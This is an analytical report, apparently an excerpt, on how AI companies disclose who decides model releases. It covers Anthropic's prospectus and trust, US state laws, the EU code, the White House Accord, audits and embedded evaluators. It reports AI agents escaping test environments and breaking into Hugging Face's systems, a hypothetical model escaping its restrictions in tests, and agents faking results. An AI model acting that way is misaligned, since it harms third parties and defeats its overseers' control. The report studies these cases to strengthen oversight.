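Buying the tenth of the stock needed to enforce the trust would have cost up to $94 billion at the first day's closing price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion. That figure excludes the 28% of the stock that Amazon and Google held between them in Class N shares, which presumably don't count because they carry no general vote. By contrast, a shareholder needs a stake of only $2 million to sue over the board's duty to balance profit with the public benefit. Anyone who first bought shares at the listing can't enforce the trust until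 November 2027.

The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. They are the parties most likely to know about a breach, but also the most likely to have committed it or agreed to it. If the trustees neglected their duty and the founders did not object, an outsider would have to assemble one of the largest shareholdings in the world to go to court.

Changing the trust is also difficult. Stokel-Walker writes that doing so requires substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would be an important change from 2023, when the lawyers presented the shareholders' override as protection for investors. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards such a vote, investors can't use the override unless the founders join them.

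| Question | Before the S-1 | After the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | Known from certificates that outsiders obtained from Delaware | Four by the trust, one of them with an additional approval; three by a vote the founders control |
| Who chooses the trustees? | The trustees, after consulting the company | The trustees, by majority vote, after notifying a board committee |
| Is the trust agreement public? | No | Yes |
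| Is the voting agreement public? | No | Not listed by name among the exhibits |
| Which shareholders can enforce the trust? | Those with a large enough stake for long enough, but no figures | Those with 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year |
| Who approves a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under company policy | No further decision-maker clearly named |

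### The limits of writing for investors

Anthropic had kept the trust agreement private for about three years, during which the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Customers, regulators and people worried about its models had wanted to read the agreement, but none of them could require Anthropic to publish it. The company published it when it wanted to raise money through a stock market listing. A company that can raise enough money privately might never publish such a document.

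The prospectus also contains only some of the financial information that affects whether a company can afford to stop. Sharma suggests asking how a company would cope with a 90-day delay, and the filings allow a rough answer. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. It had $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the year after September, or about $17 billion every 90 days if spread evenly. Existing models would keep earning money during a delay, so Anthropic can apparently afford to wait.

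Google can make some of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, and Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the targets. Securities rules allow companies to redact confidential details that aren't material to investors. Without the targets, readers can't tell whether delaying a model by three months could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in financing, which would help them judge the pressure on its executives.

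Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All their new shares are Class N, so they gained no general votes. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts still determine when Anthropic can draw on some financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to influence a release. But these rights are the kind of power that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raised concerns about, and a table of shareholders' votes doesn't show them.

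The prospectus's tone also reflects its intended readers. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. A company has good reason to write that way for potential investors, though Anthropic did include warnings that few other prospectuses would need.

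### A second prospectus

Anthropic devoted about 69,800 words of its 240,000-word filing to risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats these risks almost entirely as threats to Anthropic's business. It includes job losses and rogue AI agents because they could hurt the company. It also lists Anthropic's frank public statements about AI's dangers as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation".

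Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes a second prospectus, called a Public Risk Statement, for people who have not invested in a company. It would describe how the company's products could harm them. Investor prospectuses began after the railway manias, when investors needed to know the risks to their money. Chakravorti connects the idea to the report that Anthropic must already produce as a public benefit corporation, and argues that the company's disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

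A Public Risk Statement would draw partly on a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor who relied too much on an algorithm and became less skilled. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of human skills. A Public Risk Statement would have to explain who checks an AI system's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

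The gap is real, but the register is an awkward basis for filling it because it covers harms from AI in general, many of which have nothing to do with Anthropic's models. A company could reasonably refuse to account for a Dutch fraud algorithm it didn't build. Chakravorti, who created the register, also has an interest in companies using it.

It is useful to ask whether a hospital's staff have the authority to overrule Claude, but the proposal would be stronger if it also covered whether anyone at Anthropic had the authority to overrule the decision to release it. In a Public Risk Statement, Anthropic could name that person, publish the charter of its safety and risk committee and report how often the committee had changed a decision. It could do this without predicting the future or estimating its share of the world's harms.

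A Public Risk Statement would also need readers who could act on a false answer. Investors can sue over material falsehoods in a prospectus, so companies check every sentence with lawyers. If nobody could sue over a Public Risk Statement, it might resemble Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, which contains useful facts that the company chose itself.

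## What do laws and government agreements require companies to disclose?

No law in force in early December 2026 requires an AI company to name the person who can stop a model's release, or to publish cases in which an executive overrode a safety objection. State laws require large developers to publish how they review risks before a release, and to send regulators confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The EU's code of practice asks companies to explain, mainly to officials, how they decided to go ahead with a model.

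### Three state laws with nearly the same wording

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

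OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than the revenue threshold. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would be exempt from most of the duties, however powerful its models were. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would still require it to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released, such as the release date and intended uses, but the act's main penalties apply only to large developers.

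California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts in two stages. From January 2027, large developers must register with the state, publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of internal risks. From January 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and have an outside audit. The delay to the framework matters little, because California already requires the same companies to publish one.

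### What companies must publish about their decisions

Each law lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, two of which concern decisions. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry out the framework.

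New York requires slightly more than the other two states. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's *SB 53* and the Illinois law require it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

Suppose Heron's developer wrote, "Senior leaders review the risk assessment and the safeguards before every release." That would probably be enough in Illinois, but New York's regulator might object that it contains hardly any detail. A company could also describe its review meetings at length and still not disclose who has the final say when the reviewers and the chief executive disagree.

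In 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended a draft of SB 53 to require developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in an emergency. The final law has no such requirement. Even under the draft, a company would not have had to say who had the authority to shut a model down.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps the company took under its framework. It does not have to name the person who approved the release or describe the objections of those who opposed it.

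### How the penalties affect what companies write

All three states can penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework. So if a company chooses to state in its framework who decides, that arrangement becomes enforceable.

For example, Heron's framework might promise that the board's safety committee approves every release. If the chief executive released Heron without asking the committee, New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the framework had promised only "a review by senior leaders", the chief executive could have complied by holding a short meeting.

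Like the risk of investor lawsuits, the laws therefore give companies a reason to be vague, and the ten topics don't clearly prevent this. It's also uncertain whether states can enforce promises that a company makes outside the framework the laws require. If a state enforced only OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI might face no penalty for breaching its Preparedness Framework.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

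Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out lawsuits by private parties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California's law does not expressly rule them out. This may leave more room for cases like the one four nonprofits brought in November under California's unfair competition law.

### A form that asks who owns the company

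New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement must identify the company's main owners and points of contact for officials, but it does not have to identify the people who make decisions about models.

On the form, a private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. OpenAI would therefore have to name its Foundation and Microsoft, whose stakes are already public. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%. Anthropic might have nobody to name, because its co-founders' controlling share carries no financial stake and may not count as an "interest" in the company. Companies don't have to state who elects their directors, so Anthropic wouldn't have to mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

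The company must also name three people whom officials can contact with questions. These contacts don't need any authority over models, and neither state will publish their contact details. In New York, a company that files false information on this form faces a penalty of $1,000 a day until it corrects the information.

### How one risk assessment reaches different readers

Between them, the laws require companies to disclose information to the public, regulators and, from 2028 in Illinois, independent auditors. These audiences have different access to some information, such as internal risk assessments.

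Suppose Heron's developer hasn't released the model but wants to use it for research without close supervision. In a test of whether Heron would try to escape its restrictions, it gets onto the open internet in 3 of 20 attempts. The chief safety officer reads the assessment and blocks the plan, but the chief executive overrules the officer and the research begins.

The public learns none of this. A company has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party for use, so Heron doesn't trigger one. The public can read the company's framework, which has to explain how the company manages the risks of internal use in general.

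Regulators receive more information than the public does. California makes companies publish their frameworks but report their catastrophic risk assessments to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). California, New York, and Illinois all require large developers to send a state agency a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company and the agency agree on another schedule. Developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois.

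An honest summary would mention that Heron had escaped three times. It wouldn't have to mention the block or the chief executive's decision, because the laws require companies to summarize only the risk assessment, not what they did with it. Journalists couldn't get the summary through a freedom of information request, because the laws exempt it.

The test result also wouldn't count as a "critical safety incident", which a company must report within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. The laws exclude deceptive behaviour that a company deliberately provokes in a test. If Heron had deceived its developer in the same way during ordinary work, the company might have had to report it.

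The Illinois auditor could learn the most. Developers must give auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor examining whether the chief safety officer has real power would have good reason to ask when someone last overruled that officer.

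The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the audit's findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and the redactions still apply if officials ask for access to the report. Some of what the auditor knows might therefore never reach the public or the regulator.

| Fact about Heron | Public | State agencies | Illinois auditor, from 2028 |
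|---|---|---|---|
| How the company reviews internal use in general | Yes, in the framework | Yes | Yes |
| Heron escaped in 3 of 20 tests | No, unless the company releases Heron later | Probably, in a confidential summary | Yes, if the auditor looks at the assessment |
| The chief safety officer blocked its use | No | Not required | Probably, if the auditor asks |
| The chief executive overruled the block | Only if the auditor reports it and the company doesn't redact it | The same | Probably, if the auditor asks |

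If the company released Heron a year later, it would have to summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report. The public might then learn about the escapes, but probably not the override.

The company's directors could also hear of the override. Illinois requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Developers don't have to share a report with an officer who is accused of wrongdoing in it, so a colleague of the chief safety officer could tell the board what the chief executive had done without going through the chief executive. California has a similar system, but New York has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

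### What a company may redact

New York and Illinois allow redaction on the same grounds, and California's are very similar. A company may remove what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the full text for five years and describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

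Embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction. A company that had written "the chief executive can overrule the safety committee" would struggle to argue that the sentence was a trade secret or would help an attacker. Redaction is therefore a minor obstacle to learning who holds decision rights. The larger obstacle is that companies are not required to write such a sentence at all.

### The EU asks how the company decided

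The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if the company trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the company's revenue. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

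Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the underlying legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The two main documents the chapter requires are a safety framework and a report on each model. The framework must explain how the company divides responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking serious risks. The report must justify the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' advice informed the decision.

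The code comes closer than any American law to requiring the decision register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. If Heron's chief executive had released the model over the safety officer's objection, the company would struggle to describe the decision honestly without mentioning that officer. But the code doesn't specifically require companies to describe objections or overrides, and a company could describe responsibilities by job title or committee.

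These documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and companies can redact them only where national security law requires it. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information, so the summary could easily omit the description of how the company decided.

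A model report must cover some internal use, including how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models. But the report is due around the time the model goes on sale in the EU, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers in California may never have one.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for models already on sale by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. If Heron's developer had a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first false statement in New York.

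| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What must they disclose about decisions? | How they approach risk reviews and internal governance | How they handle both, in detail | As in California, plus an audit of senior staff's powers | Who is responsible for risks, and how the company decided to go ahead |
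| Who receives the documents? | Public: framework and release reports. State: summaries of internal risks | The same | The same, plus an auditor | AI Office: full documents. Public: summaries, where necessary |
| Are internal models included? | Yes, mostly in confidence | Yes, mostly in confidence | Yes, mostly in confidence | Partly, once the company sells the model in the EU |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
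| When do the duties begin? | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that "super intelligence" here means AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

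The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
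- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying with the accord.

The roadmap is the only item on this list that the companies have agreed to announce. They could meet every other deadline without publishing the auditor's name or findings, the internal standards or the committee's conclusions. Some companies may well publish these anyway, particularly the auditor's name.

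The roadmap probably won't cover much about decision rights either. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls are a sensible response to a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. But a company could have excellent controls and still let its chief executive release a model that every reviewer opposed.

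Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out more gaps in the accord. It has no clear penalty for missing a deadline, and the companies have to hire an auditor by a certain date but not to finish an audit. The task force will also communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The board committee's review could be the most useful part, because it gives directors a reason to ask what the safety staff are allowed to do. It is unclear from the published deadlines whether OpenAI could use its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation rather than the company's own board. If the companies reported which committee did the review and what powers it had, outsiders would learn something new about most of them.

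Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the federal government agreed to a different voluntary framework with AI companies in August 2026 and kept the text private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it and objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models. The accord is an improvement on that framework because anyone can read what the six companies promised.

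The task force has also told companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But reports to the government don't necessarily become public.

### Could a rule soon require companies to name who decides?

Only SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force, and neither requires a company to publish who can block a release. The EU code goes furthest, but signing it is voluntary. The Illinois audit may produce the first published outside opinion on how much power a company's senior safety staff have, though probably not before 2028. Even then, an auditor could discuss those powers without naming anyone or listing any overrides.

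Congress is considering a federal version of these laws. In July 2026, representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), the text published in July, defines a safety framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, the same words the state laws use. If Congress copied the rest of the states' approach, companies nationwide would have to describe their reviews but could still leave out who makes the final decision.

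A federal law could reduce what the public learns, particularly if its audit reports were not public. Illinois will let a company comply by following federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules are substantially equivalent and include independent audits.

New York could act sooner and without a new law. The office that administers the RAISE Act decides what developers must include in their disclosure statements, beyond the owners and contacts that the act lists. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could require developers to state who can block a release and who can overrule them. Companies would have to update the answer whenever it materially changed, and pay $1,000 a day for as long as it was false. The office would still have to decide whether to publish the answers.

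## How can outsiders check that the documents match what happens?

At the end of 2026, outsiders can check very little about how AI companies make decisions. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they mainly study models. They can't stop a release, and the companies can redact their reports. Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI missed repeated warnings in the summer of 2026 comes from OpenAI itself.

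### How practice drifts away from the rules

If Heron's board safety committee met before every release, as its charter requires, its minutes would show that it had followed every rule, even if it never changed a decision.

Exceptions can also weaken a rule over time. Suppose the company's framework lets staff skip a test "in urgent cases". If they skip it for one release in the first year and for nine out of twelve in the third, the requirement no longer applies to most releases, although nobody has amended it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that exceptions could also grow in contracts that give outsiders access to a company, until they cover the parts that matter.

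Sometimes a warning never reaches the person who could act on it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, because everyone involved may be acting in good faith.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw AI agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

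On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security investigation. It paused some evaluations and rebuilt the service. But the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Colleagues had seen the board in May, and others had traced an alert to it eight days before the investigation began.

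Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI still didn't realise what had happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and two days later it publicly accepted responsibility.

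The main problem was that the people who handled the July investigation lacked information their colleagues already had, not that nobody could stop the agents. The on-call staff could apparently have ended the evaluation in June, and somebody did pause evaluations in July.

OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the evaluation continue.

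OpenAI now says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This improves on the practice in June, when staff apparently continued unless they had a reason to stop. However, OpenAI doesn't identify in its account who can stop or restart a run.

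### Would any published document have shown the problem?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is mainly about assessing models, so readers would have learned little from it about what happens when an alert reaches the on-call staff during a test.

A governance map might even have reassured them. It would have shown, correctly, that someone could stop an evaluation.

A decision register would have been more useful if it covered decisions as small as the one on 27 June. The entry for the restart on 7 July would have listed the evidence the decision-makers considered. A member of the team that saw the message board in May might have noticed that it wasn't on the list, but an outsider reading the same entry wouldn't have known that anything was missing.

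Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record the delay between a warning and a proper assessment. That figure would be useful afterwards, but nobody could have calculated it in June. A company could learn something similar in advance by running drills. It could plant a harmless warning, time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act, and publish the result. If OpenAI had done this in April, it might have found the weakness before the agents did any damage.

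### Five ways to check

The main ways of checking a company differ in what the checkers can see, how much they depend on the company, and what they can do about a problem.

| Method | Access | Independence | Power | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Works for the company but reports to the board | Can recommend changes to the board | Usually nothing |
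| External audit | Whatever the law or contract provides | An outside firm, usually paid by the company | Can report failures | A summary, if the law requires it or the company agrees |
| Embedded evaluators | Many of the systems and people that employees can reach | Outsiders who need the company's cooperation | Can warn and publish | Reports with redactions |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs let them see | Depend on the company for their pay | Can alert directors, officials or journalists | Nothing, unless someone speaks out |
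| Incident reports | The company's own records | Low, unless outsiders investigate | None | An account after the event |

### Internal and external audits

Internal auditors report to the board so that executives can't easily hide bad news. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditing AI companies at three levels: the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and incident response), and the governance of decisions.

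Governance audits cover who has the right to make decisions, escalation, safety committees and the controls on overrides. Gomez and colleagues expect them to be the cheapest kind of audit and to disrupt releases the least. The audits' findings should also stay accurate for longer, because a company's decision-making structure changes less often than its models.

An auditor could pick 20 old alerts at Heron's developer and find out who received each one, what they did about it and who should have been told. This would test what the company does in practice, which an auditor can't learn from its policies alone. At OpenAI, an auditor who followed up the May observation in June might have found that no one had passed it on.

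Gomez and colleagues recommend a team led by an internal chief auditor and supported by outside specialists. Insiders can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, while the outsiders add independence. But the results go to the board, so the public may never see them, and an internal auditor at a company dominated by its founders may find it hard to be independent.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance in this way. Companies mostly commissioned tests of particular models and obtained security certificates. Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate gives some assurance that a company's management system meets the standard, but readers can't learn from it who wins when a safety reviewer and an executive disagree.

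External auditors will become more common under the White House Accord and, from 2028, Illinois law. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that audits happen after the training run. This is a serious weakness for preventing harm, but it matters much less for checking whether a company followed its rules. A good auditor could establish in 2027 whether anyone had consulted Heron's safety committee in 2026.

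### How far have companies kept their promises on embedded evaluators?

Embedded evaluators work inside a company but belong to an outside organisation. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give such evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI.

Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argues for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release, so they couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, including whether it monitors every use of a model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo does this kind of work, so it stands to gain if companies agree, but the OpenAI incident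 supports its argument.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

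The first published result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

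Readers therefore know how much they are asked to take on trust, which is better than a report with undisclosed omissions, but they still can't check the reasoning themselves. The assessment also concerned the pace of research, so it didn't test whether Anthropic's executives follow the company's rules for approving models.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The first assessments focus on the alignment of OpenAI's models and on safeguards during training and internal use. For each assessment, the organisation receives the access that it and OpenAI agree is necessary. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

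Apollo is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This is much more limited than permanent access like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He hopes OpenAI is using the pilot as a step towards meeting that commitment.

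Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher told an evaluator, "I objected to the release, and my manager told me to drop it." If there were no written record, OpenAI could keep the remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule keeps office gossip out of the report, but it can also exclude important evidence of how people really make decisions, which is often spoken.

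### Whistleblowers

Employees can see problems that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of its safety policy, an emergency system for reporting harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The company promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation.

An anonymous channel is useful when someone believes that a colleague has broken a rule or that an executive has ignored a warning. It is less useful when nobody recognises the warning. It might not have helped at OpenAI, where the team that saw the message board in May may not have realised that it had anything to report.

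Employees who report problems also risk their careers. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed in October might keep a cautious employee silent, whoever is right. Outsiders could learn more if companies published how many reports they receive, how many they confirm, and how many of the employees who gave their names still work there a year later.

### Incident reports and outside investigations

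OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident. It also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. The three took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

The investigators gained more access because they kept asking. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, and they began with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about a thousand more transcripts, which led them to revise their report substantially. A company that wanted to limit an investigation could have ended access after the first visit.

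OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues would examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The two sides also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues could therefore tell the public a great deal about what the agents did, but almost nothing about why the warnings led to no action. OpenAI says that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding, but the public has no independent report on how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings.

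METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To learn about governance failures, the investigators would also need to ask who heard about each problem and when.

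Companies can refuse outsiders' requests for information, and politicians don't always get better answers. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs he had requested or fully answered most of his questions, including how often an internal model had acted outside its authorised environment in the past year.

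State attorneys general have stronger powers. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and others have asked the company to preserve documents. These investigations might establish who knew what in May and June, but the public may not see the results without a trial or settlement.

### Can evaluators be independent?

Critics have good reason to distrust a checker paid by the company, because a checker that hopes for another contract may soften its findings without being asked. METR reduces this problem by taking no payment for assessments such as the one at OpenAI, though the investigators used free access to OpenAI's models. Not every organisation can afford to work without pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the companies pay into a common fund managed by an independent body.

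Besides paying evaluators, a company can influence them by choosing whom to admit and whether to invite them back, and it may one day offer them jobs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make models safer, but it differs from checking the company on the public's behalf.

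Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team checks software that could endanger astronauts. That team has its own managers, budget and technical staff. They contrast this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the regulator let Boeing check itself. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

Evaluators can still judge independently without all these protections. METR's reviewers wrote in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about that risk. Among other things, they criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its wording. Eight months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. One example can't rule out subtler pressure, but it shows that public criticism needn't end an evaluator's relationship with a company.

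The review also shows that evaluators have limited power, since Anthropic didn't need METR's agreement to use or release the models in question. A company can also decline a test. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### What bank supervisors have

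Amodei has cited bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators. The comparison is apt in one respect, because bank supervisors also work inside the companies they watch. But Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three things that Anthropic's plan lacks:

- The bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, because the money comes from the state or a compulsory levy.
- The supervisor can escalate a concern from a question to a warning and then to an order, and the bank knows in advance what comes next.
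- The supervisor can take action, for example by freezing a product, blocking a dividend or making the bank raise more capital.

The last of these affects how people respond to the others. If an evaluator asks Heron's developer why it shortened its tests, the company can give a vague answer and carry on, whereas a bank that gave its supervisor the same answer would have to consider what the supervisor might do next.

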